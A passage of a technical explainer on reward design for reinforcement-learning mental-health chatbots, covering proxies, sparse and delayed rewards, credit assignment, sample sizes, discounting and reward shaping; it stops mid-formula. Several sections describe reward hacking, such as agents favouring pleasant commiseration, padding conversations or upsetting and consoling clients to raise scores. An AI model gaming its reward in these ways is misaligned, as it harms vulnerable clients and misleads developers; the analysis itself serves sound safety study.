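# Reward specification when outcomes are sparse, delayed and hard to measure: the case of mental-health dialogue agents

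## How a dialogue agent learns from reward, and what therapy asks of it

A mental-health dialogue agent is a program that talks with people about their distress, by text or voice, to try to ease it. Current agents run on large language models, networks that have learned from vast amounts of text to predict which words come next. Predicting text well does not make a program a good counsellor, so developers train it further. One method is reinforcement learning, which scores the agent's replies and trains it to make high-scoring ones more likely. Reward specification is the choice of how to score them. This choice is hard in mental-health support because the *target outcome* is a lasting improvement in the mental health and functioning of the client, the person who talks to the agent. That improvement happens weeks after the conversations, if it happens at all, and the instruments used to detect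 it make errors.

Industry estimates put the number of mental-health chatbots above a hundred, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Enters the Mental-Health Chat With Little Scientific Evidence Behind It*, a Wall Street Journal story from June 2026. At least one company says it trains its chatbot with reinforcement learning. Slingshot AI's *Slingshot Launches Ash, the First AI Designed for Therapy*, the July 2025 announcement of its app, lists reinforcement learning on "both immediate and longer-term signals" as the last of three training phases. Dartmouth College's chatbot Therabot instead learned from therapist–patient dialogues that a team of experts had written, as Psychiatric News (2025) reported. The therapy platform Talkspace says it trained its chatbot Tee on messages between therapists and clients, among other material.

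### The training loop

A client writes a message and the agent replies. Something then scores the reply or the whole conversation. Training adjusts the network's numerical settings to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely and replies like the low-scoring ones less likely, and the cycle repeats with the updated agent.

The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing the next reply, given the conversation so far. A language model's policy gives each possible reply a probability and draws one at random according to those probabilities, so a developer can draw several replies to the same message and compare them. Suppose a client writes that she has stopped seeing her friends, and four replies drawn from the policy receive scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. Their average is 0.5. Training raises the probability of the reply that scored 0.8, lowers that of the reply that scored 0.2, and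 leaves the other two roughly unchanged. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, uses this comparison with the group's average. Adding ten points to all four scores would change nothing, because only the differences between them affect training.

*Reward* is the number that training raises. An *episode* is the stretch of interaction that one total reward covers, which may be a reply, a conversation or a whole course of therapy. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025), which studies assistants that complete tasks for their users, uses episodes of two lengths. A turn-level reward encourages replies that draw positive emotion from the user, and a separate reward for success and efficiency covers the full dialogue, because success takes planning over several turns.

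The notation is short. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, describe how Slingshot AI trained a version of Ash, and they treat a conversation as a chain of decisions. The state *s* is the dialogue up to the client's latest message, the action *a* is the agent's reply, and the policy π(*a* | *s*) is the probability of that reply in that state. If each reply *t* earns a reward *r*ₜ, an episode of *T* replies has the total

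*R* = *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*_T

and training looks for the policy with the highest *R* on average.

Fine-tuning on written dialogues, the kind of training Therabot had, needs none of this. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), fine-tuning trains a model to match the text of its examples one word-piece at a time, whereas reinforcement learning from human feedback works on the whole response and provides information about which responses are better and which to avoid. Fine-tuning on expert dialogues is safer in one respect, since nobody has to devise a score that training might then distort. But it trains the model to write what the experts considered good replies, without using any evidence of whether such replies made clients better. Reinforcement learning could in principle use that evidence, which is its main attraction for therapy.

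*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026) illustrates every part of the loop. It concerns the first psychiatric interview, in which a clinician takes a history and forms a provisional diagnosis. A language model generated patient scenarios, and the agent interviewed a simulated patient in each. An AI grader scored the transcripts against a clinical rubric, and GRPO used the scores to update the policy. After training, 32 psychiatrists played patients in 60 matched pairs of consultations, one with the trained agent and one with the same model before training. Fifteen other psychiatrists graded the transcripts without knowing which was which, and they rated the trained agent higher in 46 of the 60 pairs. The trained agent took a median of 60 turns per interview, against 8 for the untrained model, and its largest gains were in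 history-taking, so much of what it learned was presumably to keep asking questions.

Intake suits the method because the transcript contains most of what a grader needs, such as whether the agent asked about earlier medication and whether its diagnosis fits the scenario. To grade therapy, a grader would need to know how the client fares a month later, which the transcript does not show. Schmidgall and colleagues claim competence in interviewing and diagnosis but make no claim about outcomes in real care.

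### Proxies and how they fail

When developers cannot score the target outcome, they use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that serves as the reward instead. Often the proxy comes from a *reward model*, a second model that learns to score replies from human judgements. People read pairs of replies and mark the better one, and developers fit the reward model to those choices so that it can score replies no person has read. Lambert calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective".

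Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, write the true objective as *r*\* and the proxy as *r̃*, and define the proxy gap as

Δ = *r*\* − *r̃*

A gap between the proxy score and a reply's true worth does no harm if it is the same for every reply, because training uses only the differences between scores. The harm is clearest when the proxy reverses the order of two replies. For example, a reply that gently questions a client's belief that everyone despises him might have a true worth of 7 and a proxy score of 5, while one that simply commiserates has a true worth of 4 and a proxy score of 8. Training will then favour commiseration, which raises the reward but worsens the client's prospects.

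This is called *reward hacking*, which means raising the reward in ways that do not serve its intended purpose. It requires no cunning, because the update rule strengthens whatever scored well. It is an example of *Goodhart's law*, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Wang and colleagues describe how this usually develops. Early in training, higher proxy scores do go with better replies. Under stronger optimisation, the policy drifts towards replies unlike any used to develop the evaluator, and these can score well for superficial signs of quality even when they are poor.

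### Sparse, delayed and hard to measure

The difficulties of designing rewards for therapy are separate problems, though people who work on them tend to list them together. Solving one may do nothing to solve another.

A reward is *sparse* when it is zero or absent at almost every step. A combination lock with ten thousand settings gives a reward that is sparse but neither delayed nor hard to measure, because only one setting opens the lock, and it does so at once and unmistakably. Filling in the missing rewards helps only if the added numbers carry information. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the example of adding a positive constant to every reward, which removes the sparsity but provides nothing new to learn from. The paper attributes the difficulty to a low value of *I*(*A*; *Z* | *S*), a quantity from information theory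 that measures how much knowing the action *A* taken in a state *S* reduces uncertainty about the total reward *Z*. When this value is close to zero, the agent can learn almost nothing from its rewards, however many it receives.

A reward is *delayed* when it arrives long after the replies that led to it. If a shower's temperature changes half a minute after each turn of the tap, a bather who keeps turning the tap will feel every change accurately but blame the wrong turn. Working out which earlier action caused a later result is called *credit assignment*. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the literature often confuses delay with sparsity, and it separates two reasons for delay. Sometimes success needs further steps, as in a standard test problem where the agent must pick up a key long before it reaches the door. Sometimes the outcome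 is only observed late, and actions taken in the meantime matter little. Therapy plausibly has both kinds of delay. Trust built in the first week can make a disclosure possible in the sixth, and a questionnaire in the eighth week may register a change that took place in the third. According to the survey, most methods of credit assignment rely on recency, so they credit whatever happened just before the result, whether or not it was responsible.

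A reward is *hard to measure* when the score itself is wrong. If a company pays its help desk for each ticket closed, the score is frequent and prompt, but clerks can raise it by closing tickets without fixing the problems. More data will not remove this systematic error, whereas the random error of a cheap kitchen scale averages out over enough weighings.

Chess shows why sparse and delayed rewards should be distinguished from rewards that are hard to measure. A game gives one result for perhaps forty moves, and only at the end, but that result is exact. A program can also play itself millions of times, so it can improve even if it learns slowly from each game. In therapy, the outcome is sparse, delayed and also measured unreliably, and nobody can run a million courses of treatment to average out the errors. Success at games is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning can cope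 with therapy.

### A course of 240 replies

Suppose a client has one session a week with an agent for eight weeks, and the agent gives 30 replies per session, or 240 in total. At the end, the client fills in one questionnaire, such as the PHQ-9, a nine-item self-report scale for depression that runs from 0 to 27, with higher scores being worse. If the questionnaire is the only source of reward, then *r*₁ to *r*₂₃₉ are all zero and *r*₂₄₀ depends on the questionnaire score, with a lower score giving a higher reward.

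The scale of the example is realistic. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* reports that participants in the Therabot trial used the chatbot for about six hours on average and answered questionnaires after four and eight weeks. One of the trial's lead researchers equated the six hours with about eight therapy sessions.

That one number has all three difficulties. It is a single score for 240 decisions, and it arrives about eight weeks after the opening reply. It also depends on how the client's week went, any change of medication, and how candidly she fills in the form. Developers can shorten the episode, which gives eight rewards per course if each session counts as an episode and 240 if each reply does. But someone or something must then judge whether each session or reply did the client good before anyone can know.

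There are six obvious places to look for a score:

| Source of reward | Scores in one course | Wait | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client's questionnaire | 1 | Up to eight weeks | Mood on the day; clients who leave early never answer |
| The client's ratings | 8, if she rates each session | Minutes | A pleasant session need not be a useful one |
| Continued use | 7 possible returns after the first session | A week | Recovery can end use, and dependence can prolong it |
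| A clinician who reads transcripts | As many as the clinician has time for | Days | The transcript omits the client's life outside it |
| An AI judge | 240 | Seconds | The judge's own biases |
| A simulated client | 240, in as many courses as the developer likes | Seconds | No real person's health is involved |

A simulated client is a language model that plays the client and, in some systems, also outputs a score for how the client feels. In the intake study, the simulated patient supplied only the conversation, and the reward came from the separate AI grader. Wang and colleagues note that an agent trained with an AI judge is trained toward one model's approximation of human values, including that model's blind spots.

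The quickest and most plentiful scores are the least direct measures of a client's recovery, but companies tend to use them because they are easier to collect. Zhu and colleagues write that they could not measure change on the PHQ-9 at Ash's scale because surveys burden users and dropouts bias the results, whereas the app logs every return automatically. They also argue that clients have to come back in order to benefit. That is a fair point, though clients can return without recovering, and Zhu and colleagues do not train on returns alone. According to *Training Ash, Slingshot AI’s foundation LLM for psychology*, by Ash's computing supplier Nebius, the reward has combined expert comparisons, users' ratings and returns, and an AI judge's verdicts, with the expert comparisons weighted most heavily.

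## Why one late and noisy number teaches slowly

A developer can train an agent on the final questionnaire alone, with one PHQ-9 score for eight weeks and 240 replies. The standard method can use a single reward at the end of an episode, and on average it changes the policy in the right direction. But the errors average out only over a great many clients, and the agent learns nothing about replies it never gives.

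### The policy gradient

GRPO and most of its relatives are forms of the *policy gradient*, which estimates from sampled episodes how to change a network's settings so as to raise the average reward. For one course of therapy with a single final reward *R*, the estimate is

*g* = (*R* − *b*) × [∇ log π(*a*₁ | *s*₁) + ∇ log π(*a*₂ | *s*₂) + … + ∇ log π(*a*_T | *s*_T)]

Here *T* is 240, and π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) is again the probability of reply *t* given the dialogue so far. The gradient, ∇, is a list of the rates at which the quantity after the symbol rises as each setting in the network rises. So ∇ log π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) is the direction in which to adjust the network to make reply *t* more likely. The factor in front is the final reward minus a *baseline* *b*, the result one would expect for such a client. GRPO's group average is one such baseline. The factor determines how far training moves in that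 direction, or in the opposite direction if the factor is negative.

The logarithm corrects for the policy drawing common replies more often than rare ones. Suppose a network has a single setting that chooses between a common reply, with probability 0.8, and a rare one, with probability 0.2. In the usual setup, the gradient is 0.2 when the network draws the common reply and −0.8 when it draws the rare one. Weighted by frequency, these cancel: 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. Subtracting a baseline therefore leaves the average estimate unchanged, and a well-chosen baseline reduces the noise. However, one rare reply moves the setting four times as far as one common reply. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), which studies agents trained over long interactions, identifies these large gradients from rare actions as one source of unstable training.

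Suppose that comparable clients finish at 10 on the PHQ-9 and this client finishes at 7. With the sign reversed so that higher is better, *R* − *b* = −7 − (−10) = 3. Training makes all 240 replies more likely, each with the same multiplier of 3. If the agent told her in the second week to stop taking her antidepressant without seeing her doctor, and she ignored it, that reply gets a 3 too. If another client's course ends at 14, every reply in it gets −4, including any good advice.

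Over enough courses these mistakes cancel, because courses with the harmful reply end slightly worse on average. But the difference is so small that this takes many courses. If the reply worsens the final score by half a point, and final scores vary around their average with a standard deviation of 6 points, then about 47% of the courses containing it still end better than average. Training reinforces the reply in those courses and discourages it in the other 53%, so the model learns to avoid it only from the small difference between the two.

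A common refinement credits each reply only with the rewards that come after it. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this refinement in a method for stabilising language-model training. The refinement makes no difference when the only reward is a questionnaire at the end, because that reward comes after every reply.

### Why longer courses make the estimate noisier

The sum in the formula has one term for each reply, and each term is random because the policy drew the reply at random. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) shows that when no single action has much influence on the result, the variance of the estimate is roughly the variance of the reward times the variance of the sum. The terms are uncorrelated, so the variance of the sum grows almost in proportion to their number. Li and colleagues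 compare the sum to a random walk, which strays further from its start the longer it lasts.

Going from one session of 30 replies to a course of 240 therefore multiplies this variance by about eight, even if the reward is no noisier. By the reasoning in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023), a batch eight times as large would restore the old precision. In that paper's test, an agent had to recognise handwritten digits, and the experimenters lengthened the stretch of later rewards credited to each answer. The number of attempts needed to reach 99% accuracy rose roughly linearly with the length of that stretch, though the fit was worse for short stretches and large models. The digits appeared at random regardless of the agent's answers, so the task lacked the dependence between turns that makes conversation hard. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) derives the same approximately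 linear growth for language-model agents that receive one reward after many turns.

Noise can also ruin a training run. Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, and it improved until the gradient suddenly surged and performance fell. To prevent this, they used a baseline that changes during the answer and gives more weight to answers with the largest accumulated gradients. With this baseline, sampling four answers per problem matched the performance of sampling 32 with the usual average.

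That improvement depends on sampling several answers to the same problem. A developer can sample four replies to one client's message, but can't send the same client through the same eight weeks four times. The baseline for a whole eight-week course therefore has to come from other people, who started with different problems and circumstances, and those differences remain in *R* − *b* as noise.

Salimans and colleagues propose avoiding the growing sum with evolution strategies. This method tries random changes to a network's settings, keeps each change fixed for a whole episode, and moves the settings towards the changes that scored well. The randomness enters once per episode instead of once per action, so this part of the noise does not grow with the episode's length. In therapy, each altered network would need its own clients, and the noise in their final scores would remain. *Agentic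 ESOpt*, which applies the idea to language models, acknowledges that learning can still become harder over long tasks as final results become sparser or less useful for separating good runs from bad.

### How many clients it takes

Whatever the update rule, the final scores must contain enough information to distinguish a better agent from a worse one. Ordinary trial statistics show roughly how much data this takes. The calculations below are illustrative and assume values for the spread of PHQ-9 scores and the rate of a rare event.

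**Illustration 1: a small difference in depression.** Suppose half the clients talk to version A of an agent and half to version B, and the final PHQ-9 has a standard deviation σ of 6 points in each group. To detect a true average difference *d*, each version needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / *d*²

clients. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, counting errors in both directions, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding the difference if it exists. For a difference of 1 point, *n* is about 565. For a tenth of a point it is a hundred times larger, about 56,500 per version, because the difference enters the formula squared.

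Changing one reply in 240 probably has an effect smaller than a tenth of a point. A change of habit, such as asking one more open question in every session, affects many replies and could plausibly have a larger effect. Adjusting for each client's first questionnaire also helps. If first and last scores correlate at 0.5, the adjustment removes a quarter of the variance and reduces 565 to about 424.

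The figure of 56,500 does not apply to each training update, because individual updates don't have to be statistically significant. Many small, uncertain updates can add up, and one course provides some evidence about many habits at once. But a developer who wants to know whether the updates improved the agent still has to run the comparison.

**Illustration 2: a rare harm.** Suppose a grave event, such as a suicide attempt, occurs in 1 in 1,000 courses, and a new version would halve that rate. Detecting the difference with the same error rates takes about 47,000 clients per version. The old version's group would then have about 47 events and the new version's about 23 or 24.

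Policy gradients also handle rare events poorly. A batch of 100 courses has about a 90% chance of containing no such event, in which case the update includes no information about it. When one does occur, the update penalizes all 240 replies in that course equally. The average score on a scale like the PHQ-9, which measures ordinary symptoms, will barely differ between the two versions.

Waiting for the outcome slows learning further. Li and colleagues describe mathematics models that learn over hundreds of updates, with answers that a computer can score almost at once. If each update had to wait for a fresh set of eight-week courses, 200 updates would take 1,600 weeks, or about 31 years. Developers could enrol new clients every day and update the model continually, but then each questionnaire score would partly reflect replies from a policy that had since changed. Li and colleagues list this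 mismatch between the policy that produced the data and the policy in training as a separate cause of instability.

### What discounting costs

One way to reduce the noise is to give a reply less credit for results that come long after it. A *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, does this by multiplying the reward by γ once for every step in between, so reply *t* receives γ^(*T* − *t*) × *R* instead of *R*.

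**Illustration 3: discounting over 240 replies.** With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the final result is weighted by 0.99²³⁹, or about 9%, at the first reply. The table gives the weights at several points in the course for this discount and a milder one.

| Reply | Weight at γ = 0.99 | Weight at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| First reply of session 1 | 9% | 79% |
| First reply of session 5 | 30% | 89% |
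| First reply of session 8 | 75% | 97% |
| Last reply of session 8 | 100% | 100% |

Salimans and colleagues explain when discounting helps. If the effects of actions fade quickly, discounting removes much of the noise and adds little bias, and they consider it critical to the success of reinforcement learning on Atari video games. If the effects last, discounting introduces a bias that more data cannot remove. One hopes that the effects of winning a client's trust in the first session will last. At γ = 0.99, training would give that session less than an eighth of the credit it gave to the opening of the final session.

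As a rule of thumb, the effective planning horizon is 1/(1 − γ) steps. At γ = 0.99, that is 100 replies, or a little over three sessions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) conjectures that performance tends to drop when this horizon is shorter than the episode. Its evidence comes from an agent that tunes a search algorithm, which is very different from therapy, but the horizon is calculated the same way. Raising γ to 0.999 extends the horizon to 1,000 replies but brings back most of the noise.

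Discounting can also change which behaviour scores best. Suppose the reward is the final PHQ-9 score with its sign reversed, and a client will finish at 10 whatever the agent does. At the first reply, a reward of −10 that arrives after 240 replies is worth about −0.9, but one that arrives after 300 replies is worth about −0.5. The agent can therefore improve its discounted reward by sending 60 more messages in the same eight weeks, even though the client is no better off. If the reward is instead the improvement since intake, the incentive reverses for clients who get better, because their reward is positive and shrinks with every additional message.

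### Replies never tried and events never seen

The final scores reflect only the replies an agent gives, so a helpful strategy that it never tries earns no reward and stays untried. In reinforcement learning, deliberately trying uncertain actions is called *exploration*. A language model explores a little whenever it samples a reply at random, but its samples stay close to what it already does. If a useful strategy needs five particular moves over several sessions, and the current policy makes each with probability 1 in 20, the whole sequence turns up in about 1 course in 3 million.

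*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the learner never tries the better action. Each episode has two steps, and the learner sees only the total reward. The first step is worth 0.20 whatever the learner does. At the second step, action A is worth 0.20 and action B is worth 0.19, so A is better. But the learner could instead believe that the first step is worth nothing, A is worth 0.38 and B is worth 0.39. Both explanations predict a total of 0.39 when the learner chooses B, so if it settles on the wrong one, it keeps choosing B and every result matches its prediction. One trial of A would expose the error, because the total would be 0.40 instead of 0.38. The loss is only 0.01 per episode, but it continues however many episodes the learner runs.

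Therapy also has *hidden state*, facts that affect the result but do not appear in the dialogue. A client may lose her job in the sixth week and never mention it, or a new friendship may help her more than the agent does. When the agent draws its replies at random given the dialogue, such events are not systematically related to the reply it draws, so they make *R* noisier without favouring the wrong reply on average. In records of human therapists, hidden state can also influence the choice of reply. A therapist may choose a cautious reply because the client sounds desperate, and a program that learns from the written transcript may conclude that cautious replies make people worse.

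In principle, an agent could correct errors of this sort by exploring, that is, by trying more replies and seeing what happens. But ethics soon limits exploration on real clients, because an agent can learn from outcomes that a reply does harm only if it gives the reply to people and some of them are harmed. Even in the rare-event comparison above, about two dozen clients in the worse group would suffer an event that the other version would have prevented.

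Developers can respond by restricting what the agent may try or by moving the trials into simulation. Cenacchi, Richards and Cao (2026) did both in *Learning When to Ask*. They trained a screening agent for depression and post-traumatic stress entirely on 276 simulated patients built from recorded interviews, citing the scarcity of clinical time and the ethical constraints on it. The agent asked standard questionnaire items word for word. Its learned policy proposed follow-up questions, which were checked against safety rules. The policy also decided when the agent spoke, within fixed limits. Such restrictions prevent the worst trials but also keep the agent from discovering useful behaviour outside them.

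### When outcomes alone are enough

An agent can still learn from a single final score in some settings. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, assume that the score is the sum of unseen rewards for the separate steps, and estimate those rewards by least squares. A shopper could similarly work out the price of each item from many receipts that show only totals, provided the baskets differ enough. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, show that an agent can learn efficiently even from one good-or-bad verdict per episode, if the verdicts follow a statistical formula of known form with unknown parameters.

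Chen and colleagues study how much the lack of step-by-step rewards slows learning in general. Their answer depends on *coverability*, written *C*. The definition uses one fixed collection of situations and replies for each step of the episode, shared by all available policies. *C* measures how badly the best such collection under-represents what some policy would encounter. It is small when all the policies lead clients into much the same situations and large when each policy leads somewhere different.

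When *C* is moderate, the learner reaches a policy within ε of the best after a number of episodes of the order of

*C* × *d* × *H*³ / ε²

where *H* is the number of steps, *d* measures how complicated the learner's candidate explanations are, and the total reward lies between 0 and 1. The formula leaves out constants and logarithms. Chen and colleagues compare it with a known method that sees a reward at every step, and find that outcome-only learning costs about *H* times more. They call the two almost equivalent, which is fair in a branch of theory where the alternative is exponential growth. For a course of 240 replies, a factor of *H* could still mean 240 times as many clients. If each session counts as one step, it is 8.

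Besides coverability, the guarantee requires that the learner's candidate explanations include, at least approximately, the true rewards and the true value of each reply. Working back one step from any candidate's valuation must also give another valuation within the learner's range. The method also requires new data in each round, collected by following the new policy for the first step and then switching to a fixed reference policy, then repeating this with the switch after the second step, and so on up to *H*. For a 240-reply course, one round would need 240 clients, nearly all of whom would be passed to a different agent part-way through treatment.

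*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves a companion result for learning from existing records, which requires no experiments on clients. Outcome-only data is again worse than step-by-step data by at most a factor polynomial in *H*, provided the records cover the situations and replies that the new policy will produce. The bound on the error scales as *H* to the power 3/2 divided by the square root of the number of episodes, so episodes that are eight times longer require 512 times as many for the same guarantee. This is a worst-case bound, and actual learning may do much better. But if the old agent never gave a certain kind of reply, its records can't show how well that reply works, however many there are.

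The exponential gap appears in an example with only two steps. Chen and colleagues let the learner choose a direction in a space of *d* dimensions, where one direction, unknown to it, is best. The first reward rises as the choice gets closer to that direction, and the second falls by the same amount. A learner that sees both rewards can use either as a guide and needs on the order of *d*² episodes. For a learner that sees only the total, the two changes cancel, so every wrong choice gives the same average total and only the right one gives more. This learner can only try one direction after another, and the number of episodes it needs grows exponentially with *d*. Doubling *d* roughly quadruples the number of episodes for the first learner and squares it for the second.

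Something similar could happen in therapy. A conversation about a bereavement may leave a client worse this week and better next week by about the same amount, so the final score shows no difference between agents that handle it badly in different ways. Exact cancellation is a mathematical construction, though, and nothing suggests that it is typical of treatment.

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, assumes that later steps blur the effect of earlier ones, and so reaches a more pessimistic conclusion than Chen and colleagues. If a fraction η of the distinguishable difference survives each step, the trace of an early step shrinks exponentially with its distance from the outcome. In one of Emadi's examples, with η = 0.9 and a modest initial difference, a million outcomes are enough to judge steps up to about 110 before the end. By the same formula, judging the first of 240 replies would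 take at least about 860 billion courses, or at least about 110 if η = 0.99. The number needed therefore depends heavily on how fast the effects of a reply fade, which nobody has measured for a therapy dialogue. Emadi attributes the conflict with the more favourable theorems to coverage, because in his setting the shortfall in coverage grows exponentially with the number of steps.

Therapy dialogue is probably like the favourable case when a developer makes small adjustments to an agent that already works. The new policy stays close to the old one, clients raise much the same subjects, and the benefits of separate sessions may roughly add up. Finding a new strategy that spans several sessions looks more like the hard case, because it leads to conversations that no earlier client has had.

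Even the favourable half of this judgement is uncertain. No two long dialogues are identical, so coverage can be good only if many different histories can be treated as the same situation when choosing a reply, and nobody knows how to group them. The theorems of Chen, Jia and Emadi also assume that the learner observes the state that determines what happens next, but a transcript omits most of a client's life. Finally, the total benefit may not be the sum of each reply's benefit, since good advice may help only if earlier replies have built trust, and one cruel reply can undo a month of good ones.

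## Spreading a late reward over earlier replies

A developer who can't wait eight weeks for a questionnaire can add rewards along the way, a practice known as *reward shaping*. Shaping easily changes what an agent learns. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and rewarded every move toward it. They didn't penalize moves away from the goal, so the program rode in small circles near the start. A chatbot that is rewarded whenever a client cheers up, but not penalized when she gets upset, could likewise collect more reward by repeatedly upsetting and consoling her.

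### Rewarding change

Ng, Harada and Russell worked out in 1999 which extra rewards are safe. They give every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its *potential*, which is a guess at how promising the state is. When a reply takes the conversation from state *s* to state *s*′, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus

*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose a client's distress, on a scale from 0 to 100, goes from 60 to 50, then 55, then 40 over three replies. Let the potential be distress with its sign reversed, and ignore discounting by setting γ to 1. The three replies earn +10, −5 and +15, which add up to 20, the total fall in distress. The values in between cancel:

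(60 − 50) + (50 − 55) + (55 − 40) = 60 − 40

This is a telescoping sum. The agent gains nothing by upsetting the client and then soothing her, because moving her from 40 to 55 earns −15 and bringing her back to 40 earns +15. With discounting, the extra rewards over *T* replies also telescope, and their discounted sum is γ^*T* × Φ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀).

The agent can influence the potential at the end of the conversation but not Φ(*s*₀), the potential before its first reply, so the theorem requires the potential to be zero once the episode is over. In the example, closing the conversation moves the potential from −40 to 0 and adds a final reward of +40, for a total of 60. If the client finished at 10 instead, the extra rewards would be 50 during the conversation and 10 at the close, again totalling 60. Since the extra rewards have the same total in every conversation with this client, the policy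 that was best without them is still best with them. This is true of any potential, even a poorly chosen one. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any extra reward without this form changes the best policy in some environment.

Leaving out the last shaping reward can make training favour the worse conversation. Suppose the real reward is the improvement in a client's depression score a month later. Conversation A lowers her distress from 60 to 20, and her depression score improves by 2 points. Conversation B lowers her distress only to 45, but her depression score improves by 6. With the last shaping reward, the total reward is 62 for A and 66 for B, so training favours B. Without it, the totals are 42 and 21, so training favours A.

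Since the totals never change, the benefit must come from how much reward each reply is credited with. Again ignoring discounting, the extra rewards after reply *t* sum to −Φ(*s*ₜ). If training credits a reply only with the rewards that follow it, it judges reply *t* on *R* − Φ(*s*ₜ), so the potential works as a baseline that depends on the current state of the conversation. A potential that predicts the final result well removes much of the noise, while a poor one can add noise and slow learning, though the best policy stays the same.

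### Rewarding the level of mood

A developer might instead reward the agent for the client's mood at every turn. If mood is 100 minus distress, the three replies in the example earn 50, 45 and 60. Ten more replies of small talk at the same mood would earn another 600, whereas they would earn nothing if the agent were rewarded for changes in mood. Any scale on which an ordinary turn scores above zero rewards the agent for keeping the client talking. If the developer instead penalizes distress at every turn, ten more turns at a distress of 40 lose 400 points, so the agent gains by ending the conversation, even if it has to drive the client away.

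Paying for the level also credits the wrong replies, because a client's mood after a reply depends mostly on what came before it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, measured how much this matters when training agents for emotional support. An AI judge scores each reply to a simulated client on how well it meets the client's needs for understanding, comfort and encouragement to act. The unmet needs form three coordinates, *x*, *y* and *z*, and the client's distance from having every need met is

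φ = √(*x*² + *y*² + *z*²)

When the researchers pooled all turns from a group of conversations to compare replies, an 8-billion-parameter model rewarded for the distance itself scored 18.2 on the EMPA benchmark, up from 13.3 before training. The model scored 38.5 when rewarded for the change in distance. The gap shrank to 31.5 for distance and 34.0 for change in distance when they compared only replies at the same turn number, which removes much of the difference between early and late turns.

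### When the potential is the whole objective

MICA's reward for reply *t* is the fall in distance, *r*ₜ = φₜ₋₁ − φₜ. Each reply also gets credit for later progress through its *return*, the discounted sum of its own reward and all that follow:

*R*ₜ = *r*ₜ + 0.95 × *r*ₜ₊₁ + 0.95² × *r*ₜ₊₂ + …

The second reply in the distress example has an immediate reward of −5 but a return of −5 + 0.95 × 15 = 9.25. Unlike the immediate reward, the return credits the reply if it was a painful question that made the later relief possible, but it gives the same credit if the relief had nothing to do with the question.

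Returns vary systematically with the turn number and immediate rewards do not, so the two signals need different comparisons. Zhang and colleagues run four conversations from each starting scenario. They compare each return with the others at the same turn, and each immediate reward with those from all turns of all four conversations. They then rescale the two results and average them with equal weight. This method doesn't require the four conversations to share an identical state at later turns, which is impossible once their first replies diverge.

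The main comparison is informative because every method used the same changes in distance and differed only in how it assigned them to replies.

| Training | What each reply is credited with | EMPA score, Qwen2.5-7B | EMPA score, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 15.7 | 68.9 |
| GRPO | The conversation's total | 28.2 | 73.6 |
| REINFORCE++ | Its immediate change | 50.3 | 78.3 |
| MICA | Its immediate change and its return | 58.2 | 84.2 |

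Assigning credit more finely clearly helped on EMPA. The researchers also adapted EMPA for training, although a different model judged the test. The 32-billion-parameter model gained only 1.7 points on each of two other tests of emotional skill.

Zhang and colleagues name potential-based shaping as their inspiration, but the theorem that such shaping preserves the optimal policy doesn't help MICA, because its agents have no separate reward. Without discounting, their total reward is φ₀ − φ_T, the improvement according to the judge. If the developers cancelled the φ_T term, as Ng, Harada and Russell require, every conversation from the same start would earn the same total and the agents would have nothing to learn. Discounting makes quick relief more valuable, since an improvement ten turns later counts for only about 60% as much.

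Rewarding change does not entirely remove the incentive to prolong conversations, either. When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight on returns from 0 to 1, the average test conversation grew from 26.9 to 32.3 turns. They consider this desirable because support often takes sustained interaction. But the number of test cases passed peaked at 9.0 out of 30 with equal weights and was 8.4 with returns alone.

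The judge's scoring may contribute to this. In a sample dialogue the researchers publish, a client celebrates learning to parallel park, and the judge gives the agent one point on each of the three needs in 11 of 12 turns. Subtracting one score from the next protects against padding only if the score does not change when nothing useful happens. If nearly every pleasant reply earns these points, the client's distance from the target shrinks simply because the conversation continues. This is an inference from one dialogue, and the researchers do not report it as a fault.

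### Redistributing credit within a conversation

*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate reward for how the conversation ends. Its 2,222 scenarios include comforting a distressed user, calmly refusing a demand, repairing trust after the agent's own mistake and getting to know a stranger. A simulated user has two scores from 0 to 100, one for negative emotion and one for the relationship with the agent, and updates both after every reply. Each scenario defines a realistic good ending and a clear failure. The outcome reward is +1 at the good ending, −1 at the failure and 0 if the scores finish where they began. Each score contributes half of the reward.

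GRPO converts this outcome into one number, *A*, for the whole conversation, by comparing it with other attempts at the same scenario. To distinguish between replies, Zhu and colleagues compute a progress score *p* for each one:

*p* = ½ × (fall in negative emotion ÷ 100) + ½ × (rise in relationship ÷ 100)

They then subtract the conversation's average progress, *p̄*, so that the credit for a reply is

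*A* + 15 × (*p* − *p̄*)

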